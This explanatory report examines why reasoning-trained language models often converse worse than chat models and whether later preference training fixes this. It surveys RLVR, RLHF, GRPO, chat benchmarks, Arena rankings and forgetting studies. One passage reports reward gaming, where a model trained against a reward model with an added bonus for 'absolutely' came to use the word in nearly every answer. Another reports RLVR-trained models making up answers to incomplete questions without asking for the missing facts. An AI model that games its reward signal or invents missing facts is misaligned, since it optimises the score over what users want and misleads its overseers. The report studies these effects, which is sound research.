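# Why reasoning-trained language models lag in conversation, and whether preference optimisation after reinforcement learning repairs it

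## What are reasoning-trained models, and how is conversational quality measured?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developer first trains it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting model has a broad command of language but does not reliably answer questions. All later training is called post-training, and it aims to make the model useful, capable or safe.

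Since OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 appeared, developers have put much of their effort into training models to reason through problems at length, in writing, before answering. This has greatly improved the models' mathematics and programming. But some of them give worse answers in everyday conversation than models trained for chat, so some developers now add a final round of training on preferences to close the gap. Judging whether that works requires knowing what each stage of training rewards and how researchers measure conversational quality.

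### What each stage of post-training rewards

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. The developer collects prompts with good example answers and trains the model to assign a higher probability to each token of those answers. SFT uses no reward, so a different answer that a user would have liked just as well gets no credit. The examples can include reasoning. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) fine-tuned small models on about 6,000 answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, each preceded by a written plan, so that the models learned the format before reinforcement learning.

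Reinforcement learning trains a model without example answers. The model generates its own attempts, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scorer is a reward model, a second network trained on human judgments of which answer is better. It reads the prompt and the whole answer and outputs a single number. Tone, clarity and length affect the score to the extent that they swayed the people who made the judgments. RLHF needs no reference answer, so it works for a poem or a holiday plan as well as for a sum. However, the reward model only approximates human judgment, and training will exploit its quirks. Bhaskar and colleagues deliberately added a bonus for answers containing the word "absolutely", and within 100 training steps the share of answers with that word rose from 3% or less to 95% or more.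 Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the same sort of paired judgments without a reinforcement-learning loop.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the same training loop but replaces the reward model with a check. *Magistral*, the French company Mistral's paper on its first reasoning models, describes how the check works. For mathematics, a program extracts the final answer from a marked box and compares it with the reference, allowing for different ways of writing the same expression. For code, it runs the solution against 20 tests, allowing four seconds for each. An answer gets 0.1 for using the required format and a further 0.9 for being correct. Mistral added another 0.1 for keeping the problem, reasoning and answer in one language, because outputs from early runs without this bonus often mixed English, Chinese and Russian. It also subtracted up to 0.1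 from responses that came close to the length limit.

Requiring answers that a program can check limits what a developer can train on. Mistral started with 699,000 mathematics problems. It removed incomplete problems, as well as proofs and multi-part questions, because a program cannot easily check answers to those two types. That left 501,000 problems, which a difficulty filter reduced to 38,000.

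In the notation of Bhaskar and colleagues, lightly condensed, the two objectives are:

$$\text{RLHF:}\qquad \max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(y,x)\,\big]$$

$$\text{RLVR:}\qquad \max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;(z,y)\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,\mathbf{1}\{y=y^*\}\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer, $\pi_\theta$ is the model with adjustable weights $\theta$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and sampled answers. In the RLHF line, $r$ is the reward model's score. In the RLVR line, the bold 1 equals one when the answer matches the reference $y^*$ and zero otherwise, so the average is the share of correct answers. The letter $z$ stands for the reasoning that comes before the answer.

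*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) includes an extra term in the RLHF objective, $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which penalises the model more as its output probabilities drift from those of a fixed reference model. Mistral dropped this penalty from its own runs, on the grounds that the model drifts substantially anyway.

A correct answer receives full reward under RLVR even if its prose is curt or muddled, whereas a pleasant answer with a wrong number may still score quite well under RLHF.

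### One sum, four answers

Neither formula fixes how to change the weights. The usual method for reasoning models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced for its DeepSeekMath model. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each against the rest of the group. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the form for right-or-wrong rewards. The "advantage" of answer $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

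$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Suppose the prompt is 27 + 48 and the model produces four answers, two of them correct. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5.

| Sampled answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 65 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 75 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 74 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

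Training then raises the probability of every token in the two correct attempts, including the reasoning, and lowers it for the other two. A limit on the size of each step keeps a single batch from changing the model too much. If only one answer had been right, its advantage would have been about +1.73 and that of each wrong answer about −0.58, so training reinforces a correct answer more strongly when it is rare.

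If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Mistral filters such groups out. If all four are correct but one explains the carried digit clearly while the other three are barely readable, they still receive the same reward, so training doesn't favour the clear one.

GRPO can use rewards from any source. Bhaskar and colleagues ran it on chat prompts with a reward model, which seldom gives two answers exactly the same score and can score the clearer one higher.

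### The reasoning trace

The text $z$ is the reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought, where the model works through the problem before replying. Mistral instructs its model to write the trace between an opening and a closing marker, to be "as casual and as long as you want" there, and then to give a concise summary that presents the final answer. Evaluators normally remove the trace before grading, and users normally see only what comes after it. Google, for instance, does not expose Gemini's own trace, so Bhaskar and colleagues had to prompt Gemini for a simulated one. A long trace takes more time and money to generate, but a rambling trace does not by itself make the reply rambling.

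There are different ways to train a model to reason. Mistral trained Magistral Medium by reinforcement learning alone, starting from an existing chat model. It trained the smaller Magistral Small first to imitate reasoning traces from Magistral Medium, then by reinforcement learning. In this report, "reasoning-trained" covers both models, as well as models trained only to imitate reasoning traces.

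### What makes a good conversation

Yin and colleagues print a chat prompt from a teacher who needs help with a science project for a first-year secondary class and asks whether to supply more information first. The best reply is probably a short yes and a question or two about the class. A complete project plan would be correct, in a way, but it would miss what the teacher asked, and no verifier could score either reply.

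A reply has good conversational quality if it is relevant to the request, clear to the user, and suitable in tone and length. It should also follow instructions, include a clarifying question when the request is ambiguous, and take into account what the user said in earlier turns.

A program can check a few of these, but most of the rest need a judge. IFBench, a test of instruction following, has 294 prompts with constraints a program can check, such as putting three numbers in the 22nd sentence.

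A single score for chat can hide a loss that a user would notice, because a model can improve on one measure of conversational quality while getting worse on another. Bhaskar and colleagues took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, fine-tuned it to reason before answering, and then trained it against a reward model. Its score on the chat benchmark WildBench rose from −7.0 to 50.4. Over the same training, its score on IFEval, which tests simple checkable instructions such as a ban on commas, fell from 75.6 to 57.1.

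### How the chat benchmarks keep score

Nearly all measures of conversational quality use a public vote as their reference point. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a website where visitors type a prompt and compare two anonymous models' answers side by side. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), visitors can continue the conversation before choosing one of four buttons (A is better, B is better, tie, both are bad), and the site reveals the models' names only after the vote. The site opened in May 2023 and had gathered over three million votes by the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).

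Elo and Bradley–Terry, statistical methods borrowed from chess and other paired contests, turn the votes into ratings. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated 100 points above another is expected to win about 64% of their decided comparisons.

Live voting is too slow and expensive for developers to test a new checkpoint (a saved state of the model) every few days. The automatic benchmarks replace the voters with a judge model, a language model that grades or compares answers.

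**AlpacaEval 2** has 805 fixed instructions. GPT-4 Turbo writes the baseline answer to each, and a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo outputs the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate, on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 means it is on par with the baseline.

Judge models favour long answers, and *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this. It fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preferences from which model answered, how difficult the instruction was for the baseline, and the difference in length between the answers. It then sets the length term to zero and recomputes the win rate, as though both answers had been equally long. Before the correction, telling GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or verbose moved its score between 22.9 and 64.3. The correction narrowed that range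 to between 41.9 and 51.6, which greatly reduced the effect of these instructions but did not remove it.

**Arena-Hard** uses prompts from the voting site. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, began with 200,000 prompts and removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and anything not in English. A language model then rated each prompt on seven qualities, such as specificity and complexity, and the researchers sampled 500 from the high-rated topics. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, first writes its own answer to the prompt, then compares the tested model's answer with one from GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4, on a five-point scale. It makes each comparison twice, with the order of the answers swapped, giving 1,000 judgments per model.

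The judge is instructed to consider whether an answer is helpful, relevant and concise, and to treat asking for clarification as better than guessing when a prompt is ambiguous. These criteria cover a fair share of the conversational qualities described above. The prompts cover less, since *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) reports that over 57% of them concern coding and debugging.

**WildBench**, Lin and colleagues' own benchmark, has 1,024 tasks from logs of real chatbot conversations, and some tasks include up to four earlier turns. Each task comes with a checklist of five to ten questions. For an essay on the G20 summit, the checklist includes whether the text exceeds 1,200 words and whether its language is poetic, both of which the user had requested. GPT-4 Turbo applies the checklist in two ways.

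- WB-Reward compares the answer with those of three baseline models of differing strength, and gives +1 for much better, +0.5 for slightly better, 0 for a tie, and the same values with a minus sign for worse. A slight win turns into a tie if the winner is longer by more than a set number of characters.
- WB-Score grades the answer alone from 1 to 10, then subtracts 5 and doubles the result, so that a borderline answer gets zero.

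Bhaskar and colleagues, for example, adapt this by comparing models with a single GPT-4 reference and multiplying the score by 100, so their −7.0 for Llama means that Llama did slightly worse than the reference on average.

| Test | Prompts | Judge | Compared with | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | whatever visitors type | visitors | another anonymous model | open-ended rating |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 0 to 100, parity at 50 |
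| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4-0314 | 0 to 100, parity at 50 |
| WildBench, WB-Reward | 1,024 | GPT-4 Turbo | three baseline models | −1 to +1, parity at 0 |
| WildBench, WB-Score | 1,024 | GPT-4 Turbo | nothing | −8 to 10 |

Scores from different versions of Arena-Hard are not comparable. Version 2.0 has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative writing prompts, and uses GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 as the judge, according to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, a summary of the benchmark's code repository. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scores 55.7 on the leaderboard that Li and colleagues published for the original version, but the same model scores 10.6 in Bhaskar and colleagues' run of version 2.

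Scores also depend on the judge, even within one version of a benchmark. Yin and colleagues had two judges grade the same model's AlpacaEval 2 answers. The score was 61.2 with Alibaba's Qwen2-72B-Instruct and 21.9 with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The better of their models stayed ahead under both judges. Scores are therefore useful for comparing models within one study, but their absolute values mean little outside it.

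In this literature, "alignment" means agreement with what users prefer. Li and colleagues define it as alignment with human preference, and Lin and colleagues use the word this way when they label their comparison of WildBench, Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval and a fourth chat test as one of "LLM alignment benchmarks". A reader who knows the word from AI safety might expect these benchmarks to test whether a model is honest or refuses dangerous requests. WildBench excludes toxic conversations because Lin and colleagues wanted to measure capability, not content moderation.

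These alignment benchmarks are also public. Li and colleagues released Arena-Hard and the code that built it, Dubois and colleagues released theirs, and outside groups such as Bhaskar's and Yin's run the tests on their own models. The non-public evidence consists of ratings that a company collects from its own human evaluators, on prompts that nobody else can see.

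## How large is the gap, and which models show it?

One of the earliest signs of a gap came from in-house ratings of o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024 as an early version of its first reasoning model. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that human trainers compared its answers to difficult, open-ended prompts with those of GPT-4o, the company's chat model at the time, without knowing which model wrote which. They preferred o1-preview by a large margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some language tasks. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, names "personal writing" as a category where they preferred GPT-4o.

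That result is now old, and public votes have been more favourable to o1-preview. Arena (2026), the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena, ranked it 188th of 427 models on 22 November 2026, ahead of the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, which were 236th and 251st. o1-preview also ranks above both on Arena's creative-writing board. Arena's voters and the earlier raters saw different prompts, so both results can be right, but o1-preview was probably never a weak chat model overall.

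o1-preview and GPT-4o also differ in much more than reasoning. Claims about a gap rest on three kinds of comparison, and it is easy to quote one as evidence for another:

- a reasoning-trained model against a chat model, which shows what a user gets from each but not why they differ
- one model before and after reinforcement learning, which shows what that training did to its conversation
- one model with its reasoning trace switched on and off, which shows whether writing the trace helps or hurts the reply

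### Reasoning models against chat models

Bhaskar and colleagues ran their chat tests on four small open models that other groups had trained for mathematics. The table compares these with the ordinary chat models from the same families. WildBench scores here range from −100 to 100, with 0 meaning parity. Creative Writing v3 gives a score out of 100, based on a judge model's grades for 96 story chapters.

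| Model | Reasoning training | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard 2.0 | Creative Writing v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | none (chat model) | 22.2 | 37.1 | 10.0 | 49.8 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | SFT on reasoning traces | 15.8 | 47.7 | 17.5 | 68.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo | reinforcement learning | 4.9 | 35.4 | 8.5 | 53.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SFT on reasoning traces | −29.8 | 16.2 | 6.3 | 40.1 |
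| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | none (chat model) | −7.0 | 32.1 | 5.1 | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | SFT on reasoning traces | −10.2 | 23.8 | 6.1 | 60.0 |

On WildBench, every reasoning-trained model scores lower than the chat model in its family, but the gap varies widely. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is 52 points behind. One step on the judge's scale, such as from "similar" to "worse", is 50 points, so the judge rated its answers about one step lower on average. The Llama version is only 3.2 points behind, which is equivalent to one answer in sixteen dropping by a step.

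The gap is much less consistent on the other three tests than on WildBench. OpenThinker2 beats Qwen's chat model on all three, and its average over the four tests is 37.4, against 29.8 for the chat model. DeepSeek's Llama model wins on Arena-Hard and creative writing but loses on AlpacaEval. Only DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B loses on every test.

Bhaskar and colleagues present the WildBench scores as evidence about RLVR, but three of the four models were not themselves trained with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek made its two by fine-tuning smaller models on text from R1, and the OpenThinker team also fine-tuned on reasoning traces. DeepSeek started its 7B Qwen model from a version of Qwen already specialised for mathematics, which may be part of why it does so badly. SimpleRL-Zoo's developers did use reinforcement learning, but they applied it directly to a base model, meaning one with no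 post-training. The resulting model's shortfall against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could therefore come from its lack of chat training.

DeepSeek's larger distilled models are also weak in conversation. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, compared the 14B version with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, averaging four runs per test and using only open-ended prompts where possible. The distilled model scored 15.5 on AlpacaEval 2, against 39.2 for the chat model, and 7.3 out of ten on MT-Bench, a chat test, against 8.6. The 32B distilled model scored 18.9 on AlpacaEval 2, less than half the 14B chat model's score. On Creative Writing v3, the 14B distilled model again scored slightly higher than the chat model, 55.6 to 53.1.

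Results on instruction following are also mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that the 14B distilled model scored lower than the chat model on IFEval (72.6 against 78.6) but much higher on the instruction-following part of LiveBench (73.1 against 59.4).

Reasoning can also be blamed for a loss that something else caused. The small Llama model's IFEval score fell from 75.6 to 57.1, but when Bhaskar and colleagues put a second copy through the same reward-model training without reasoning, its score still fell to 61.2. Most of the loss therefore occurred without reasoning. They attribute it to the reward model, which has trouble telling whether an answer followed a specific instruction.

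### One model before and after reinforcement learning

Bhaskar and colleagues ran the cleanest test of what RLVR does to chat, a small experiment in the appendix to their paper. They took two copies of Llama-3.1-8B after SFT, one that writes a reasoning trace and one that answers directly. From a public set of mathematics problems they kept 8,172 of medium difficulty, meaning that one of the models could solve them in 20% to 80% of its attempts, and trained both copies on these alone for 120 steps.

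| Model | Stage | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning trace | before | 18.8 | 29.7 | −1.6 |
| With reasoning trace | after | 24.7 | 28.5 | −1.8 |
| Without trace | before | 13.0 | 26.8 | −10.6 |
| Without trace | after | 21.5 | 25.3 | −7.4 |

Both copies improved at mathematics, and their chat scores barely moved. AlpacaEval fell by a little over a point for each, while WildBench stayed level for one and rose for the other. This is fairly good evidence that a short run of RLVR does little harm to chat. It is weaker evidence about the runs developers do, which are far longer and start from much stronger models than these two, the better of which still got three-quarters of the mathematics test wrong.

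SimpleRL-Zoo scores 4.9 on WildBench, about 70 points above its untouched base model, Qwen2.5-7B, which scores about −66 in Bhaskar and colleagues' tests. Much of that rise probably comes from the model learning to give a complete, well-formed answer at all. Still, reinforcement learning does not seem to have damaged this model's conversation.

A pair of Mistral models on Arena's board suggests that a full production run can end differently. Mistral built Magistral Medium from its chat model Mistral Medium 3. Arena's voters put Mistral Medium 3 in 193rd place and Magistral Medium in 293rd, and the two rank 172nd and 275th on the creative-writing board. This is the nearest thing to a before-and-after comparison by human voters, and it shows a large drop. However, Arena gives only ranks for these older models, and Magistral came with its own instructions for laying out answers, so voters may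 have disliked the layout for reasons unrelated to the training. But the starting point was a finished chat model, so missing chat training can't explain the result as it might for SimpleRL-Zoo. Mistral's later Ministral 3 reasoning models have a preference stage after reinforcement learning.

These tests mostly grade single replies, but a conversation can also go wrong when a model answers too soon. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *ICPO* with two Qwen chat models (1.5B and 7B) that they trained with GRPO on mathematics problems for 600 steps. Their test turns a school-level word problem into a conversation in which a simulated user opens with a vague version and supplies the missing conditions over the following turns. The score is the accuracy of the model's final answer. They also sorted replies into seven types, including answer attempts, requests for clarification, hedging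 and refusals.

After ordinary RLVR, the models were more likely to answer an incomplete question outright. In one example, the user asks about a total without giving the size of the daily rewards it depends on, and the RLVR model makes up an answer instead of asking for the figure. Wang and colleagues also found that conversations in which a model made its first attempt later tended to end with better answers. This is a correlation, but it fits their explanation that an early guess introduces a wrong assumption, which the model then fails to drop.

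The accuracy figures need more care than the paper gives them. Wang and colleagues write that RLVR impairs multi-turn conversation, yet multi-turn accuracy went up:

| Model | Training | Mathematics, six-test average | Multi-turn accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | none added | 16.9 | 17.0 |
| | RLVR | 22.9 | 26.1 |
| | ICPO | 23.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | none added | 27.7 | 35.4 |
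| | RLVR | 37.8 | 47.2 |
| | ICPO | 38.2 | 55.4 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the rise under RLVR to better mathematics, which is plausible. RLVR harms the models' behaviour, but this shows up in accuracy only when they are compared with models trained with ICPO, Wang and colleagues' own method. ICPO adds problems from which a language model has deleted one or two conditions, and rewards any reply to them that asks, discusses, hedges or declines. The resulting models are about as good at mathematics as the RLVR ones and 6.7 and 8.2 points better in conversation, so ordinary RLVR missed gains that rewarding such replies could capture. Wang and colleagues report an improvement over RLVR of about 75%, but that is the gain over the models with no added training. The average gain over RLVR, calculated from their results, is about 22%.

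The finding is narrower than its wording suggests, because every conversation in the test is a mathematics problem given to the model in pieces. But the test does detect a fault that AlpacaEval cannot, because each AlpacaEval conversation ends after one reply.

### The same model with thinking on and off

A reasoning trace can make replies worse, but the trace itself does not seem to be the problem, because the effect reverses with training. Bhaskar and colleagues told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a chat model with no training in long reasoning, to plan inside a marked section before responding. Its WildBench score fell from 16.3 to −14.5 and its AlpacaEval score from 42.0 to 21.8. But when they trained matched pairs of small models against a reward model for chat, the versions that reasoned first generally did better. The pair built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 50.4 on WildBench with reasoning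 and 42.0 without.

Arena lists many models in two versions, so we can make the same comparison using human votes. The table gives ranks from Arena's main and creative-writing boards, both dated 22 November (Arena, 2026). A lower number is better. Each of the first five is a single model with a switch for reasoning. For the last three, the developer trained separate reasoning and chat versions from the same base, so they belong with the comparisons of reasoning models and chat models.

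| Model | Main board: thinking | Main board: non-thinking | Creative writing: thinking | Creative writing: non-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47 | 54 | 27 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76 | 81 | 47 | 37 |
| Grok 4.1 | 60 | 69 | 85 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 135 | 131 | 132 | 117 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 165 | 141 | 148 | 151 |
| Qwen3-235B (2507) | 173 | 136 | 166 | 154 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 208 | 174 | 217 | 229 |
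| Olmo 3.1 32B | 312 | 257 | 306 | 255 |

Differences of a few places mean very little. In the weekly standings reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *AI大模型周榜* (2026), only six points separate the models in 22nd and 30th place. The larger differences on the main board are mainly between separately trained chat and reasoning models. In all three of these pairs, voters ranked the chat version higher, by 34 to 55 places. Results are mixed for models whose thinking can be switched on or off. Anthropic's Claude is the most consistent family, with the thinking version ranking higher in each of eight pairs on the main board, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.7.

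Some of these results reverse in creative writing. Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 both do better there without thinking, but better overall with it. GPT-5 Chat ranks 138th for creative writing, ahead of GPT-5 at high reasoning effort in 163rd, but on the main board GPT-5 Chat is 126th and GPT-5 at high effort is 113th. Other models, including Grok 4 Fast and Qwen3-Next, go against this pattern, so it is at most a tendency.

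Arena publishes scores as well as ranks for two recent models. Claude Opus 4.6 has 1,503 points at high effort (a setting that lets the model reason for longer) and 1,496 in its plain version. Opus 4.7 has 1,501 and 1,494. In both cases, the seven-point lead means the high-effort version would win about 51% of decided votes against the plain one. IT之家 gives margins of error of three and four points for the high-effort versions, so the leads are probably real but close to the smallest difference the votes can detect. High effort adds one cent to the cost of the median task for Opus 4.6 and nothing for Opus 4.7. The setting may not add much reasoning on ordinary chat prompts.

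### The frontier in late 2026

The twelve highest entries on Arena's main board, from Google, Anthropic and Meta, all run at a high or maximum reasoning setting. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 1,527 points. If the gap means that models that reason at length are worse at chat, the top models don't show it. These models have presumably had plenty of training besides RLVR, so their ranking shows that a model can be good at both reasoning and chat, but not what RLVR alone would do to a model.

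Two features of the board favour reasoning in the comparison. The first is which versions of a model it includes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that Claude Opus 4.8 joined in June both with and without thinking. Since then, most of the leading models have joined only at named effort levels, such as Claude Opus 5, which was added in July as "high" and "max". The votes therefore don't measure how the newest models would do with little or no reasoning.

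The mix of prompts has changed as well. In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into contests between two models, and in May it started counting those votes. Arena reports that these votes lean towards longer queries, harder prompts, coding and instruction following, so its ranking of models for "everyday chat" now gives more weight to less everyday requests. These are largely the areas where OpenAI's trainers had already preferred o1-preview in 2024.

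At the frontier, getting better at technical work is still only weakly linked to getting better at chat. Claude Fable 5.2 tops Arena's web-development board with 1,824 points, and no Claude Opus 4 model is in that board's top ten. On the main text board, however, Fable 5.2 at maximum effort is level with the much older Opus 4.6, at about 1,503. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is seventh for web development but outside the top fifteen for text. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beats its predecessor K3 on web development but scores six points lower on text, a difference within the margin of error. Part of the reason may be that voters can't notice further improvements in chat, since the first and thirtieth models on the text board are only 45 points apart, so the leader would win about 56% of decided votes between them.

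## Why does training on verifiable problems leave conversation behind?

A reasoning-trained model may converse badly because it never learned to converse well, or because it learned and then lost the skill. The first problem calls for more training in conversation, and the second for gentler reasoning training or a repair afterwards.

Researchers have proposed four causes, and more than one can apply to the same model:

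- The reward for a correct answer takes no account of how the reply reads.
- Reasoning training overwrites skills the model already had.
- Habits from the reasoning trace spill into ordinary replies.
- Some reasoning models skip the preference training that chat models from the same developer receive.

### What the reward leaves out

RLVR and RLHF usually differ in their prompts as well as their rewards, so comparing an RLVR model with an RLHF model does not show which difference matters. Yin and colleagues separated the two effects. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Alibaba model with no post-training, giving each copy 15 passes through 5,000 prompts. Every run used PPO, an older optimiser than GRPO that uses a second network to predict how well an answer will score.

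The prompts were competition mathematics problems, web questions (mostly science and engineering, with some business and history), or open-ended chat requests. Either a verifier or a reward model scored replies to the mathematics and web questions, and a reward model scored replies to the chat requests.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
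| none (base model) | none | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web questions | verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics | reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

All five trained models are about equally good at mathematics. The model trained on chat requests scored 79.2 on MATH500, against 79.8 for the model trained on mathematics with a verifier, even though only 4.4% of the chat requests concerned mathematics or statistics. The verifier-trained model did slightly better on the hardest competition problems (14.3 against 11.7 on AIME, an American mathematics contest). On AlpacaEval, which tests conversation, the chat-trained model scored 31 points higher.

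The prompts contribute to that difference as well as the reward. On mathematics prompts, replacing the verifier with the reward model added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval, compared with 12.7 on web questions. Keeping the reward model but switching from mathematics to chat prompts raised the mathematics score by a further 26.9 points. Two correct solutions to a competition problem probably differ little in ways that matter to a user, so even a reward that favours good replies would score them about the same. RLVR therefore lacks both a reward for good conversation and prompts that call for it.

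More verifiable data does not make up for this. General-Reasoner-4B, another group's model, was trained with the same kind of verifier on 46 times as many web questions, and scores 30.3 on AlpacaEval.

RLVR on mathematics improved conversation here, raising the AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to 29.9 and the Arena-Hard score from 26.5 to 64.2. The model trained on mathematics trails the one trained on chat because the chat-trained model improved much more.

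Mathematics training improves chat mainly in its early stages. The mathematics model's AlpacaEval score was 3.0 after one pass through the prompts, 27.2 after five and 29.9 after fifteen, while the chat model's went from 7.9 to 42.4 to 61.2 and was still climbing. Much of the mathematics model's early gain probably came from learning to give a complete answer and stop. On Arena-Hard, 25.6% of the base model's replies ran on until they hit the 4,096-token limit, and mathematics training cut that to 3.2%. A verifier rewards finishing because an unfinished solution has no final answer to check, but once the model has learned to finish, further training against a verifier does little to improve its conversation.

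The results also held for a larger model, Qwen3-8B-Base. Training on verified mathematics raised its AlpacaEval score from 14.2 to 35.6, while training instead on chat prompts with a reward model raised it to 63.6. The two trained models scored 82.4 and 81.0 respectively on MATH500.

The study is less informative about models that reason at length. Yin and colleagues trained and tested only in non-thinking mode, on single-turn prompts, and capped training replies at 3,072 tokens. Mistral let its Ministral 3 reasoning models write up to 80,000 tokens during reinforcement learning (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026, *Ministral 3*). Yin and colleagues' runs also lasted only 60 rounds each, so slow damage might not have had time to appear.

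### Does reasoning training overwrite chat skills?

Neural networks often get worse at old tasks as they learn new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The best-known evidence that reasoning training causes this is *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025), which tested more than 20 open reasoning models. Those trained with reinforcement learning mostly kept or improved their other skills, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) often lost some. Because the models also differed in many other ways, Huan and colleagues then ran a controlled comparison on Qwen3-14B-Base using only mathematics problems.

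One copy was trained to imitate reasoning traces from a larger model, Qwen3-32B. Another was trained to imitate answers that Qwen3-32B gave with its thinking turned off. The last was trained using GRPO, with a reward for correct answers.

| Training | Mathematics average | Non-reasoning average | IFEval | CoQA | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (base model) | 27.7 | 45.7 | 69.2 | 10.0 | 35.7 |
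| SFT with traces | 49.8 | 21.1 | 42.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| SFT without traces | 32.3 | 29.0 | 41.4 | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| GRPO | 53.8 | 53.2 | 70.0 | 28.2 | 40.7 |

SFT with traces more than halved the non-reasoning average, and GRPO raised it. Huan and colleagues summarise this with a transferability index, which divides the average relative change on the other tasks by the average relative change in mathematics:

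$$\mathrm{TI}_{\text{non}}=\frac{\Delta R_{\text{non}}}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}\times 100$$

The index is +29.3 for GRPO, −41.2 for SFT with traces and −250.2 for SFT without them. The last figure is misleading. The model trained without traces lost less than the one trained with them, but its index is lower because the loss is divided by a much smaller gain in mathematics.

The non-reasoning tests also differ considerably from conversation, and none of them measures how a user would compare replies. CoQA has questions about a passage, MC-TACO (also in the average) tests common sense about time, and HaluEval tests whether a model can spot made-up statements. HaluEval normally requires a yes or no answer, so guessing would score about 50. A score of 2.3 suggests that the model had stopped answering in a form the scoring program could read, which is a real fault but different from losing knowledge.

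Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that some of this loss comes from stopping training too early. They trained the same base model on 20,480 mathematics problems with traces from the same teacher. After one pass through the data, IFEval and AlpacaEval scores had fallen, as Huan and colleagues' results would predict. After eight passes, both exceeded the base model's scores, with IFEval going from 64.2 to 68.9. HaluEval rose from 54.7 to 72.8. The model wrote its longest responses during the dip and kept returning to unproductive approaches. Its responses shortened as its scores recovered.

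Small models may not recover from the dip. Ren and colleagues' 1.7B model still had marginal or negative gains on every benchmark at the end of training and kept writing long responses. Mistral had similar trouble with its smallest reasoning model, at 3B. *Ministral 3* describes it after ordinary SFT as brittle and overly verbose, with many repetitions and replies that never ended. Mistral fixed this by training the model to match the output probabilities of Magistral Small 1.2, an existing reasoning model.

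The two studies' results differ most for SFT without traces. IFEval scores fell to 41.4 in Huan and colleagues' experiment and rose to 71.7 in Ren and colleagues'. Both used the same base model and a Qwen3-32B teacher, so the training recipe must matter a great deal. Ren and colleagues also ran a matched comparison of SFT and GRPO. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, and the results on general skills were mixed. The rule that SFT causes forgetting and reinforcement learning does not is too simple for models that start with no post-training.

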